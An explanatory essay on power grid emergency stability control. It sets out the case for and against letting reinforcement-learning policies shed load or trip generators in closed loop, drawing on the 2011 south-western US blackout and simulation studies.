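# Why grid emergency stability control is the hardest case for trusting learned policies

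## How grids are kept from collapsing, and what a learned policy would change

Emergency control, the last safeguard of an electric power grid, consists of the automatic and operator actions that stop the grid from losing stability after a large disturbance. Most of these actions deliberately cut off customers or power stations so that the rest of the grid survives, and many have to happen within a few seconds or less. Today, engineers work out in advance what will trigger each action and how large it will be.

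Researchers have trained neural networks to choose emergency actions in real time. A rule that maps measurements to actions and comes from training rather than an engineer's study is called a learned policy. Such policies have done well in simulation, but whether a grid operator should let one act on a real grid depends a good deal on how grids fail.

### Three ways to lose a grid

An alternating-current grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power stations must supply as much power as customers use and the lines lose at every instant. In *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*, Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues (2020) define stability as a grid's ability to return to such a balance after a disturbance, with practically the whole system intact. Their classification, drawn up for a task force of the engineering association IEEE, separates the ways a grid can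 lose that ability, three of which matter most for emergency control.

Frequency stability concerns the balance itself. Large generators spin in time with the grid's 50 or 60 cycles per second. If a big power station drops out, the remaining generators deliver more power than their turbines supply, and the difference comes out of the energy of their spinning rotors, which slow down. A tandem bicycle on a hill slows in the same way when one rider stops pedalling. The initial rate of fall follows from a short formula:

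$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the lost power as a share of the grid's generating capacity, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply the grid's full output. If a 50 hertz grid with $H = 5$ loses a tenth of its generation, its frequency falls at 0.5 hertz per second. If the first customers are due to be disconnected at 49 hertz, the grid reaches that point in two seconds unless other turbines pick up the load. With $H = 2.5$ it takes one second. Many grids are heading toward this lower value of $H$ because wind farms, solar parks and batteries connect through power electronics and, as Hatziargyriou and colleagues note, do not inherently contribute inertia. They can respond very fast with the right controls, but someone has to design and tune those controls.

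Voltage, like water pressure, drops where demand exceeds what the network can deliver. If a short circuit briefly lowers the voltage on a hot afternoon, when thousands of air conditioners are running, their motors slow and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. Motors that have not slowed too much speed up again once the fault is gone. The others stall and keep drawing a heavy starting current until their thermal protection disconnects them. Meanwhile, the low voltage can stall nearby motors. Voltage stability then fails within seconds, even though the original fault lasted less than a tenth of a second.

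Rotor-angle stability is the ability of generators to stay in step. During a short circuit, a nearby generator can send out very little power, but its turbine keeps driving it, so its rotor runs ahead of the others. Once protection equipment disconnects the fault, the grid pulls the rotor back unless it has gone too far ahead. A very small difference in how long the fault lasts can decide whether the generator recovers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a small test grid with four generators. The generators stayed in step after a short circuit of up to 0.583 seconds at one node, but fell out of step after a longer one.

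In 2020, the IEEE task force added two classes, one for resonances and one for instabilities caused by power electronics controls. The learned policies discussed below deal with the older three.

### From one fault to a blackout

Any of these failures can spread in a cascade, where one disconnection leads to another. Power lines run in parallel, so when one disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the others. If that overloads another line, a protection relay disconnects it too, because the relay is set to protect a single piece of equipment, regardless of the effect on neighboring lines. One type of instability can also cause another. Hatziargyriou and colleagues describe how voltage instability leads protective systems to disconnect lines, and how the resulting outages can make generators fall out of step. Each lost generator then worsens the power shortage and lowers the frequency.

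Cascades differ greatly in speed. IEEE's *Power system stability*, an overview of the field, reports that some events go from instability to large-scale blackout in seconds. The blackout of the south-western United States in September 2011 took 11 minutes, which Huang and colleagues say was still too short for operators to understand the causes and act on them. Spain and Portugal lost power in far less time in April 2025.

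The standard rule for preventing cascades, N-1, requires the grid to keep running after the loss of any single line, generator or other element. Planners can check every such loss, called a contingency, but not every combination. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single contingencies, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the spare capacity needed to survive every pair would cost far more than customers would pay. Cascades involve such combinations, and their losses are not independent of each other. Grids also need a way to respond when prevention fails. Huang and colleagues point out that large blackouts hit the United States, Europe, India and Brazil within two decades despite widespread preventive measures.

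### The emergency actions and the fixed schemes behind them

The most common action is load shedding, which means disconnecting customers. In under-frequency load shedding (UFLS), relays at many substations measure frequency and disconnect a block of customers when it falls below a threshold, then another block if it falls below the next threshold. The relays do not need to communicate because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. Under-voltage load shedding (UVLS) relays respond to local voltage in the same way, usually after a set delay. Because voltage differs from place to place and the relays do not communicate, several substations may each shed customers when shedding at one of them would have been enough.

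Disconnecting generators can also save a grid. If a region full of hydroelectric plants loses the line over which it exports power, the plants have nowhere to send their output. Their rotors speed up, and they fall out of step unless some of them are disconnected immediately. A remedial action scheme (RAS) does this by detecting a specified event, such as the loss of that line, and taking a set action, such as tripping two named generators. A gentler tool is the dynamic brake, a very large resistor that briefly burns off surplus power. The one in the four-generator test grid could absorb 400 megawatts. Heat and energy losses limit how long it can stay on. If other measures fail, operators or automatic systems can resort to controlled separation. They split the grid along chosen boundaries, rather than letting it break up at random, so that each island has a chance of balancing supply and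 demand.

Any of these schemes can shed too little load, in which case the collapse continues, or too much, which blacks out people unnecessarily and may send frequency or voltage too high.

Engineers settle the thresholds and amounts through offline studies. They choose a set of forecast conditions (such as a winter evening peak or a windy night with low demand) and a list of contingencies, simulate each combination, and look for settings that work acceptably across all of them. They then install the settings and leave them unchanged, which Huang and colleagues call "set-and-forget" operation. Control-room staff use similar studies to choose the actions they take by hand. They compare the present state of the grid with the conditions in a look-up table, find the nearest entry, and judge when and how to apply it. How well a fixed scheme works therefore depends on how closely conditions in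 the emergency match the cases studied. Wind, solar power and new kinds of demand make grid conditions more varied, so a close match is harder to secure, and learned policies aim to address this problem.

### How a network learns to shed load

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in some environment, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Huang and colleagues, most of them at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, applied it to the air-conditioner problem described above. Their environment was a simulation of a modified standard 39-node test grid, in which three substations served a load that was half air-conditioner motors.

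The state, which is the policy's input, was built here from eleven measurements: the voltages at four nodes and on the low-voltage side of their transformers, and the share of customers still connected at each of three substations. A single set of measurements cannot show whether voltage is rising or falling, so the policy received the ten most recent sets together, or 110 numbers. Every tenth of a second, it chose for each substation whether to shed 20 percent of its original load, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible actions.

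The reward is the score, and it carries all the instructions the policy ever gets about what counts as good. With the weights that the researchers settled on, it was

$$r_t = 260\sum_i \Delta V_i(t) \;-\; 150\sum_j \Delta P_j(t) \;-\; 3u_t$$

The first term penalises low voltage. $\Delta V_i$ is zero when node $i$ meets a recovery standard; otherwise it is the shortfall, expressed as a negative number. The standard requires voltage to return to 80 percent of its normal value within 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, 90 percent within 0.5 seconds and 95 percent within 1.5 seconds. The second term penalises the load shed at each substation $j$, and $u_t$ penalises orders to shed load where none remains. If any voltage is still below 95 percent four seconds after the fault, a flat penalty of 1,000 replaces the formula.

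The weights determine when shedding load is worthwhile. Suppose that one second after the fault, a node is at 85 percent voltage, five points below the standard. The penalty is $260 \times 0.05 = 13$ per step. Shedding 0.2 units of load incurs a single penalty of 30. Three more steps at the low voltage would add 39, so the policy scores better by cutting off those customers if this brings recovery forward by three steps, or 0.3 seconds. The researchers chose the weights empirically rather than deriving them from a law or a tariff. They ran simulations to find a plausible range, trained policies with several combinations from it, and kept the combination that performed best.

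Training then proceeds in episodes. In each one the simulator starts from a healthy grid and, after one second, applies a short circuit at one of three nodes for 0.05 or 0.08 seconds, or applies none at all, so that the policy also meets cases in which the right action is to do nothing. A neural network estimates, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a quantity $Q(s,a)$: the total reward to expect from taking that action now and the best available ones afterwards. After every step the training program compares the estimate with a target built from what happened next,

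$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. It then adjusts the network's weights to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to $y$. At first the program picks actions at random in order to explore. The random share shrinks until 98 percent of actions are the ones that the network rates highest. This run took 1.2 million steps and 21 hours on one workstation. No real grid could supply that experience, since severe emergencies are rare and nobody may cause them for practice.

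When training ends, the program saves the best set of weights and learning stops. The policy is then a fixed calculation that takes in 110 numbers and produces eight estimates, one for each possible action. The controller carries out the action with the highest estimate. The computing for an eight-second event took 0.13 seconds on average. The policy was tested only in simulation, where it mostly outperformed conventional relays.

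A UVLS relay applies one threshold to one voltage, while the network uses a second's worth of measurements from across the area to coordinate three substations. An engineer also chose the relay's threshold and can explain why. For the learned policy, people chose the reward, the simulator and the training faults, but training produced the rule itself, which is a large table of weights that no one can check by reading.

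### Advice, closed loop, and what is in use

A learned policy can give a grid operator advice, which a person then accepts or rejects. It can also run in shadow mode, receiving live data while engineers record what it would have done, or in closed loop, where its output acts on the grid without a person's approval. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy is fast enough to leave operators time to verify its actions when necessary. That is hard to believe when voltage must recover within 1.5 seconds. In the fastest emergencies, advice comes too late, so a learned policy could replace a fixed scheme only by running in closed loop.

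As of early December 2026, no learned policy is publicly known to run emergency stability control in closed loop on a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions. Utilities do not publicise every trial, so an unannounced one may exist. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers methods that build safety limits into the learning or the controller, has the fullest inventory of deployments. Its revised version lists these real-world cases: a tuner for gas turbines, several systems that cool data centres and other buildings, and one that adjusts combustion in four Chinese coal plants. Google's cooling system worked on a five-minute cycle, and a local control system verified each action. But emergency control may require a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Su and colleagues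 judge safe reinforcement learning "ill-suited for ultra-fast fault protection and emergency controls" at present, partly because training cannot cover every fault.

Newer papers give a similar picture. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, lists scaling to large power systems among the open problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) says deployment is difficult in part because of rare but critical contingencies, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes real-world use as still limited. These are passing remarks in introductions and abstracts, so they are weaker evidence than an inventory, but the researchers would have good reason to cite a working emergency controller if they knew of one.

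Grid operators mostly describe AI as a tool for advising their staff. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for control-room staff in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". China Daily (2025) reported that a dispatcher in the Chinese city of Jiaxing dealt with a tripping fault hours after a typhoon with the help of Qihang, an AI assistant that raises alerts and prepares work orders for the local distribution grid.

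China has also gone furthest towards letting a learned policy operate equipment. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu provincial grid that computed voltage adjustments in under 20 milliseconds, though it exchanged data with the centre's systems only every five minutes. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar installation in a provincial control centre. It handles transmission lines of 200 kilovolts and above, but its task is to keep voltages and line flows within limits in the steady state, and a conventional power-flow calculation checks each proposed action before anyone implements it. This calculation finds the grid's new balance point after an action, but does not show whether the generators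 stay synchronised on the way there, which is what matters in an emergency.

The closest case to closed-loop control is a pilot on the distribution grid of Xinchang County in Zhejiang. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that when solar output surged on 12 June 2026, a dispatch agent trained by reinforcement learning issued commands that halted hydropower units and changed how five local lines were operating, which ended a reverse flow of power. The report does not say whether a dispatcher approved the commands first. The agent's task was to absorb surplus solar power on 10 and 35 kilovolt lines, and there was no sign that the grid was about to lose stability.

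## The case for withholding trust

Habit may explain some of the reluctance to let learned policies run emergency control, but there is also a serious argument for holding back. It has five premises:

1. Severe emergencies are rare, and each differs from the last.
2. If an emergency action turns out to be wrong, nobody can undo it in time.
3. No person has time to review the action before it takes effect.
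4. Engineers cannot safely try the policy on a live grid in the conditions it is for.
5. The few real emergencies on record supply too little data to check it against.

If all five conditions hold, an operator could discover a flaw in the policy only by losing part of the grid. Good scores in simulation would then not be enough to justify putting the policy in control.

Researchers who build learned policies make several of these points themselves. Huang and colleagues note that real catastrophic events are rare, and that the power industry has little or no labelled data (records that pair a situation with the right response). Su and colleagues explain that past emergencies are a poor guide to the next one because every outage or reconfiguration changes how the grid behaves, so an action that worked before may have a different result. They also report that hardly anyone trains a policy on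 real equipment, except in settings such as buildings, where a bad action does little harm.

The point about human review comes from the south-western blackout of September 2011. FERC, which is the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated it and concluded that the companies running the grid "lacked sufficient time to take corrective actions" (FERC and NERC, 2012). Authors seem to assume irreversibility rather than argue for it. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) come close to arguing for it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, where they warn that unsafe actions can lead to cascading failures.

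### Why a trained policy might choose badly

The five premises matter because learned policies make serious mistakes, even in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary policy on nine cases in the 39-node test grid, combining three fault locations with three fault durations (none, 0.15 seconds and 0.28 seconds). They then tested it on one of those nine cases, a 0.15-second fault at node 4. At three of the four nodes they monitored, voltage missed the target set for half a second after the fault, and at two it was still too low after 1.5 seconds. Two other policies, which had the voltage limits built into their training, met the targets.

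Such failures occur partly because training rewards a good average score. Huang and colleagues chose weights that deduct 30 points for shedding 0.2 units of load. Suppose the penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points. A policy that lets the grid collapse in one training case out of 10,000 loses an average of 0.1 points per case, while a policy that needlessly sheds 0.2 units in one case out of 100 loses 0.3. Training would favour the policy that lets the grid collapse. Designers can raise the penalty for collapse, but Su and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can make a policy overly cautious and stop it from exploring.

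Learned policies can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In the simulations of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, a policy with no separate safety check kept a small grid running for an average of 164 of 200 steps in normal conditions, but lost it within 50 steps on average when the test forced a line out of service. The policy's job was to relieve overloaded lines, which is slower work, so the result is only indirect evidence about emergency control.

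### The time budget

The initial rate at which frequency falls, $\Delta P\, f_0 / 2H$, determines how long there is to act. If a 50 hertz grid with $H = 4$ seconds loses a tenth of its generation, frequency falls at $0.1 \times 50 / 8 = 0.625$ hertz per second. At that rate, it reaches 49 hertz, where this grid starts shedding load, in 1.6 seconds. With $H = 2$ seconds and a loss of 40 percent, the rate is $0.4 \times 50 / 4 = 5$ hertz per second, and frequency reaches 49 hertz in 0.2 seconds.

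| Shortfall | Inertia constant $H$ | Initial rate of fall | Time to reach 49 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 s | 0.625 Hz/s | 1.6 s |
| 10% | 2 s | 1.25 Hz/s | 0.8 s |
| 40% | 4 s | 2.5 Hz/s | 0.4 s |
| 40% | 2 s | 5 Hz/s | 0.2 s |

These times hold only if frequency keeps falling at its initial rate. Turbines and batteries that respond quickly will lengthen them, especially in the milder cases.

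A region that has just separated from its neighbours can easily be 40 percent short of power, a shortfall that would be extraordinary for a continental grid. When San Diego and the areas around it separated from the western US grid in 2011, they lost about 3,400 megawatts of imports, roughly half the power their customers were using. Frequency fell from 60 hertz to about 57.25 in 1.3 seconds, even though relays were disconnecting customers the whole time.

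Measuring, communicating, computing and opening breakers all take up some of the available time. In the 2011 event, fast protection equipment took 43 milliseconds to detect a short circuit on a single line and disconnect that line. A policy that coordinates several substations also has to collect their measurements and send out its commands, and Su and colleagues warn that these delays can make a command arrive too late to work. With 0.2 seconds available, a policy working at the pace of Huang and colleagues' voltage controller could choose an action about twice, and most of its measurements would date from before the disturbance.

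### Eleven minutes in 2011

People cannot review a control action in 0.2 seconds, and in 2011 they failed to stop a blackout that spread over about 11 minutes. It began on 8 September, when a technician in Arizona skipped a step while taking equipment out of service. This caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line that carried power towards San Diego, and protection equipment disconnected the line. The power immediately shifted to other lines. Within 40 seconds, two overloaded transformers had disconnected in the network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a smaller utility in southern California. FERC and NERC counted more than 100 notable events in under 11 minutes, which left 2.7 million customers without electricity.

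Imperial's operators planned to start extra turbines if they lost both transformers. But the fastest turbines took about ten minutes to reach full output, and a third transformer failed after four minutes. San Diego was drawing more and more of its power through a single group of lines from the north. Engineers had installed a scheme that would cut those lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, but nobody in any control room was monitoring that limit. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 megawatts by hand in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. The current passed 8,000 amps at 15:37:55, and the scheme separated San Diego 26 seconds later.

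FERC and NERC put much of the blame on poor planning and on operators' limited view of neighbouring grids. They thought earlier action could possibly have prevented the separation if operators had known about the 8,000-amp limit and had orders to shed load as the current approached it. Eleven minutes was too short for operators who did not know about the limit, but the event does not prove that it is always too short for human judgement. However, FERC and NERC concluded that no operator could have acted fast enough to save the lines in the last 26 seconds.

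### Why reversing an action does not reverse its effects

A breaker that has opened can close again, so a wrong action might seem to cost no more than the time it takes to notice the mistake. The mathematics of the grid shows why this is wrong. Huang and colleagues describe the grid's motion by an equation of the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x, y, d, a)$$

where $x$ stands for quantities such as the angles and speeds of the generators' rotors, $y$ for the voltages, $d$ for the disturbance and $a$ for the emergency action. The action affects only $\dot{x}$, the rate at which $x$ changes. Withdrawing the action alters where the grid goes next, but it does not put $x$ back where it was.

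Suppose a policy disconnects the wrong customers and reconnects them a second later. By then the rotors have moved, some motors may have stalled, and relays elsewhere may have disconnected lines, so the action that would have saved the grid a second earlier may no longer be enough.

The Arizona line in 2011 is a good example, although people had disconnected it by accident. Its operators believed they could restore it within minutes and told the regional coordinator, who then took no other steps to relieve the lines into San Diego. But with the line out, the voltage at one end was rising and falling well ahead of the voltage at the other. Closing a breaker across a large phase difference like this can damage generators or make the grid unstable, so a relay on the line prevented the breaker from closing if the difference was more than 60 degrees. According to FERC and NERC's simulation, the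 difference exceeded that limit, and there was not enough generation available to reduce it. The line was out for two hours. Generators can take much longer to return. San Diego's utility needed 39 hours to restore all of those that had disconnected.

An emergency action therefore has to be right the first time, and it can be hard to tell in advance which action is right. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis et al., 2025) simulated a type of cyberattack on a 14-node test grid. The attacker feeds a reading from one part of the grid into another, creating a loop that makes small swings grow. Two such attacks started from the same conditions and fed into the same place, but one took its reading from a network node and the other from a generator. Disconnecting the load at node 6 steadied the grid when the reading came from the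 network node, but made the swings worse when it came from the generator.

In the simulations, shedding the chosen load failed to steady the grid in 1,962 of the 2,561 cases set aside for testing, or 77 percent. These cases were contrived attacks on a very small grid, and shedding may fail much less often in ordinary emergencies. Still, the pair of attacks shows that the right load to shed can depend on the cause of the instability, so an engineer cannot always choose it from the grid's layout and prior condition alone.

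Tackett and colleagues see this as a reason to use machine learning. They trained a neural network to predict, from ten seconds of measurements, which loads would steady the grid if disconnected. When it approved a load, it was right 95 percent of the time, though it rejected about a third of the loads that would have worked. A person advising caution would object that one wrong approval in 20 may be tolerable when there is time to try again, but much less so when the first attempt permanently changes the grid.

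### No safe default

Many machines have a safe state to fall back on. A lift can stop between floors, and a building's cooling system can return to its old settings. A grid in an emergency often has no such state, because doing nothing can also cause harm.

The last half-minute before San Diego separated shows how awkward the choice can be. A remedial action scheme protected a transformer in Imperial's network. When too much power flowed from San Diego's network into Imperial's, the scheme disconnected generators in Mexico that were supplying 432 megawatts. San Diego then had to draw even more power over the lines from the north, and the current on them rose from about 8,400 to 9,500 amps. Four seconds later the scheme disconnected the line between San Diego and Imperial, which lowered the current to about 8,700 amps, still above the 8,000-amp limit.

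FERC and NERC simulated two alternatives to what the RAS did. If it had done nothing, the current would have stayed above the limit and San Diego would still have separated. If it had disconnected the line but left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps and San Diego would probably have kept its connection to the north, though Imperial's network would have collapsed in any case. The RAS did too much, but doing nothing would have led to the same blackout, and its designers had not provided for disconnecting the line without also disconnecting the generators.

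Shedding load is no safer as a general rule. After the separation, relays disconnected up to 75 percent of San Diego's load within 1.3 seconds, and the region still blacked out. Part of the cause was in Mexico, where relays cut 512 megawatts of load while about 590 megawatts of generation disconnected automatically. Frequency kept falling, which caused more generators to disconnect.

The other side of the split suddenly had too much power. Frequency at the San Onofre nuclear plant jumped from just under 60 hertz to 61.2, and both of its units shut down. A controller that sheds far too much load could expose generators to the same kind of surge.

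Su and colleagues suggest switching to a traditional controller when a learned policy's action fails a safety check. This is sensible where the traditional controller is reliable and there is time to switch. In an emergency, however, the backup must also act, after some delay, and its action may be wrong too.

### How each problem blocks the cure for another

In other settings, engineers deal with each of these difficulties by collecting more data, having a person check the controller's decisions, starting with a small trial, or reversing a change that goes wrong. Emergency control is so difficult because each of these remedies depends on something that another premise rules out.

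More data would help, but severe emergencies are rare, and nobody may cause one for the sake of data. Collecting data as emergencies happen is slow, and the grid changes in the meantime, so older records become less relevant. Human review would compensate for the scarce data by catching odd decisions one at a time, but emergency control must act before a person could review each decision.

A cautious trial may not show whether a learned policy can handle an emergency. An operator could let the policy control one substation for a year, but if no severe emergency occurred, the right action throughout would be to do nothing, and a policy that had learned nothing might pass. If an emergency did occur, the operator could not limit its size to suit the trial. Running the policy in shadow mode avoids this danger, but the grid then responds to the fixed scheme's actions. Engineers can see what the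 policy would have done, but they have to simulate what would have happened next.

Rollback fails because the grid's state has already changed. A safe default could limit the damage from all the other gaps, but one does not always exist.

Google's cooling controller, by comparison, makes a decision every five minutes, or more than 100,000 a year, and a poor one wastes some electricity until the next cycle. Engineers can learn a great deal from its mistakes because each one is small. Greater speed would not change this much. The prototype in the Jiangsu control centre computes voltage adjustments very quickly, but it handles routine conditions, so it too can build up a long record of normal operation.

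Su and colleagues propose starting with low-risk uses such as building energy management, moving on to regional grids, and only later taking on critical tasks such as frequency stability. Early pilots would test the software, the communications and the staff's ability to work with both. Engineers would learn much less from them about how a policy behaves when a region loses half its power supply, because managing a building's energy involves no comparable event.

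### Which premises are matters of degree

The argument is strongest when it treats each premise as absolute, and few of them are.

How rare emergencies are depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. The Arizona line had disconnected several times before September 2011, most recently that July, without causing a cascade. Such minor disturbances happen often enough to test whether a policy refrains from acting when it should, and how it handles the first seconds of a fault. Emergencies also have some physics in common. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) describes a simulated controller that injects power to steady generators after a fault. The controller trained on five of eight faults. It also restored stability after each of the other three in 7 to 12 seconds, about as fast as for two of the faults it had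 trained on, or faster. This weakens the claim that any new fault will cause a learned policy to fail. But the unfamiliar faults occurred on the same simulated grid, and a policy that copes with a fault in a new place may still fail when several generators are out of service or a protection scheme behaves unexpectedly.

Human review is impossible in the fastest grid emergencies because they unfold faster than any operator can respond, however well trained. This objection to trusting learned policies is weaker when a collapse takes minutes. If a policy had recommended shedding load in San Diego five minutes into the 2011 event, the utility would have had time to check the advice and carry it out.

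Some actions are also easier to reverse than others. If a controller disconnects slightly too many customers and the grid survives, those customers lose power needlessly, perhaps for hours, but operators can reconnect them. Shedding a little extra load is therefore a fairly good default when frequency is falling across a whole grid. It is a much worse default when the location of the load matters, as it did in the simulated attacks, or when the extra amount is large enough to cause a surge.

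Engineers cannot stage severe emergencies on a live grid, but they can stage smaller tests, which can expose errors in the models used for training. Su and colleagues also point out that operators already rely on simulation models to run the grid, and argue that if the models are accurate enough for today's decisions, it is reasonable to assume they are accurate enough to train a policy. They concede that nobody has fully worked out how differences between simulation and reality affect safety. Training may also settle on an action that works only because the model is wrong, since it searches through millions of steps for whatever scores best, whereas a human engineer uses the model to compare a few options.

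Severe emergencies are rare, which limits how much confidence a run of successes can justify, but each one leaves a detailed record. After one such event, FERC and NERC's investigators received more than 20 gigabytes of data, including measurements that instruments across the western grid had taken 30 times a second. They used the data to rebuild the event in a simulator and test alternatives. Huang and colleagues argue that simulation can also supply the extreme events missing from the record. That solves the shortage of training data but provides less evidence that a policy will work on a real grid, because passing a simulated test shows only that the policy works in the simulator.

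The premises also apply to fixed schemes. The one that separated San Diego in 2011 had never activated before, and nobody reviewed its action or could reverse it in time. Withholding trust from learned policies leaves schemes like this in place, so the argument also needs the premise that engineers can predict the behavior of fixed schemes better than that of learned policies. This premise has some support. An engineer can look up a setting of 8,000 amps and simulate what happens when the current exceeds it, while a neural network may react to small changes in its input that nobody thought to test. Marzari and colleagues note that tools exist to search for such inputs, but that the search quickly becomes too computationally demanding to use during training. But the advantage of fixed schemes depends on someone running the simulation, and none of the companies involved in 2011, including the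 scheme's owner, had studied what separating San Diego would do to the wider grid.

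## The case for learned policies

Supporters of learned policies object that fixed schemes keep the same settings when grid conditions change. A learned policy can adapt its action to each emergency, and a simulator can produce thousands of training emergencies in a couple of days. The alternative to a learned policy is a fixed scheme, so supporters need to show only that the policy performs better, not that it never fails.

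### Why fixed settings fall behind

Suppose a region full of hydroelectric plants exports its spare power over a single line. Engineers study a day when the line carries 600 megawatts and install a RAS that disconnects 600 megawatts of generation if the line fails. On a drier day, the line carries 400 megawatts. If the line fails that day, the scheme still disconnects 600 megawatts, and the region goes from a surplus of 400 megawatts to a shortage of 200.

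Engineers can fix this by making the amount depend on the flow. But the right action may also depend on demand, wind, and which lines and generators are in service. If ten such quantities can each be low, medium or high, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, far more than engineers could study with every contingency. A neural network also trains on only some of the combinations, but it outputs an action for all of them, using patterns learned from similar cases. The action is not guaranteed to be good, so it is very important to test the policy in conditions that were not in its training.

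Much of this research comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which makes a practical case for learned policies. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) says that operators rely heavily on actions set up at least a day ahead, often for a worst case rather than the actual conditions. Faster software does not necessarily help, because some tools considered real-time run five to 15 minutes behind events, according to PNNL's *Industry Collaboration Powers New Generation of Grid Emergency Control Technology* (2021).

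A preset action went wrong in the paired attacks that Tackett and colleagues simulated, and a recent real case comes from Spain and Portugal. Before the blackout of April 2025, operators were trying to calm oscillations, swings in power and frequency that can grow if nothing damps them. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) cites the expert investigation's finding that these actions seem to have interacted badly with the state of the grid. Voltages rose quickly and power stations disconnected across the peninsula. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that established procedures can do harm if they ignore the grid's current condition. This is a fair criticism of fixed rules, but a learned policy could have made the same mistake if its simulator had left out the effect of the operators' actions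 on voltage.

### A brake that learned from simulated faults

Researchers have argued for learned policies for more than 20 years. The first studies of reinforcement learning for grid stability date from 1999 and 2000, and in 2004 Ernst, Glavic and Wehenkel set out a general method in *Power Systems Stability Control*. They thought grids were running closer to their limits, partly because cost and environmental rules made it hard to build new lines and power stations, and partly because companies in newly opened electricity markets no longer ran the grid cooperatively. Controllers that learned from experience might make better use of existing equipment.

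A policy could gain that experience on the real grid or in a simulator. Learning on the real grid requires no model, and the policy can keep adapting as conditions change. But Ernst and colleagues warned that a policy with no experience could endanger the grid while it learned, so they proposed training it in simulation first. Engineers could then install the policy and either stop the learning or let it continue on the real grid.

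They tried the simulated route on a grid with four generators and a dynamic brake. Describing the grid's state took 60 variables, far too many for the methods of the time, so they reduced these to two: the angle between two groups of generators and the difference in their speeds. They divided the possible values into cells, and the learning program worked out for each cell whether the brake should be on or off. The resulting map still looked erratic after 100 simulated faults but had a clear structure after 1,000.

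Every training fault was a self-clearing short circuit near the same node. For the test, Ernst and colleagues moved the fault and had protection equipment clear it by opening one of the two lines that joined the halves of the grid. The grid could still survive a longer fault with the brake than without it. This test was harder than some later ones because losing a line physically changed the grid the policy had to control. But the generators and the simulator stayed the same, and the researchers assumed that measurements were exact and arrived without delay.

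In a second experiment, the policy kept learning while it worked. It controlled a device that adjusts how strongly a line resists alternating current, which can damp oscillations. Demand rose and fell in five-hour cycles, and by the second cycle of learning the policy performed almost equally well at every level of demand. Supporters can cite this as evidence that a controller can adapt to a changing grid. However, the "real" grid in this experiment was also a simulation, and the learning method occasionally tries random actions to learn their effects. This may be tolerable when the task is to damp oscillations, but it would be much harder to accept from a controller that can black out a city.

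### Load shedding against relays

A map of cells works for two quantities but soon becomes impossible as more are added. A controller that takes 110 measurements, each with ten possible levels, would need a map with $10^{110}$ cells. A neural network avoids this by estimating the value of each action directly from the measurements. Huang and colleagues used one in 2019 for their load-shedding policy on the 39-node test grid.

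They trained the policy, which sheds load at three substations, on faults at nodes 4, 15 and 21. They then tested it on 960 scenarios, which combined:

- 30 fault locations;
- four fault durations, from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds;
- four levels of demand, from 80 to 120 percent of the original;
- two versions of the air-conditioner motors, one of them with two stalling parameters raised by 10 percent.

In 462 of the scenarios, voltage would have recovered too slowly without load shedding. For these cases, Huang and colleagues compared the policy with UVLS relays and with model predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to predict the effects of different actions and solves an optimisation problem to choose among them.

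| Compared with | Cases | Share in which the policy earned a higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| UVLS relays | 462 | 92.22% |
| Model predictive control, correct motor parameters | 229 | 57.22% |
| Model predictive control, parameters off by 10% | 233 | 90.56% |

The policy therefore beat the relays in 426 cases and failed to in about 36. The percentage does not show what went wrong in those 36. The policy may have shed slightly more load than necessary or let voltage stay dangerously low.

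A higher reward also does not always mean that the policy prevented a collapse the other method would have allowed. In one scenario that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, they applied a 0.1-second fault at node 3 with demand at 120 percent and the altered motors. The learned policy scored −1,272, model predictive control −1,548 and the relays −3,779, which counts as two equal wins for the policy. Under the relays, voltage at all three substations was still too low three seconds after the fault cleared, even though the relays had shed 120 megawatts more than the policy at one substation and about 15 megawatts more at another. Model predictive control, like the policy, brought voltage back to the required level, and it scored lower mainly because it shed about 41 megawatts more.

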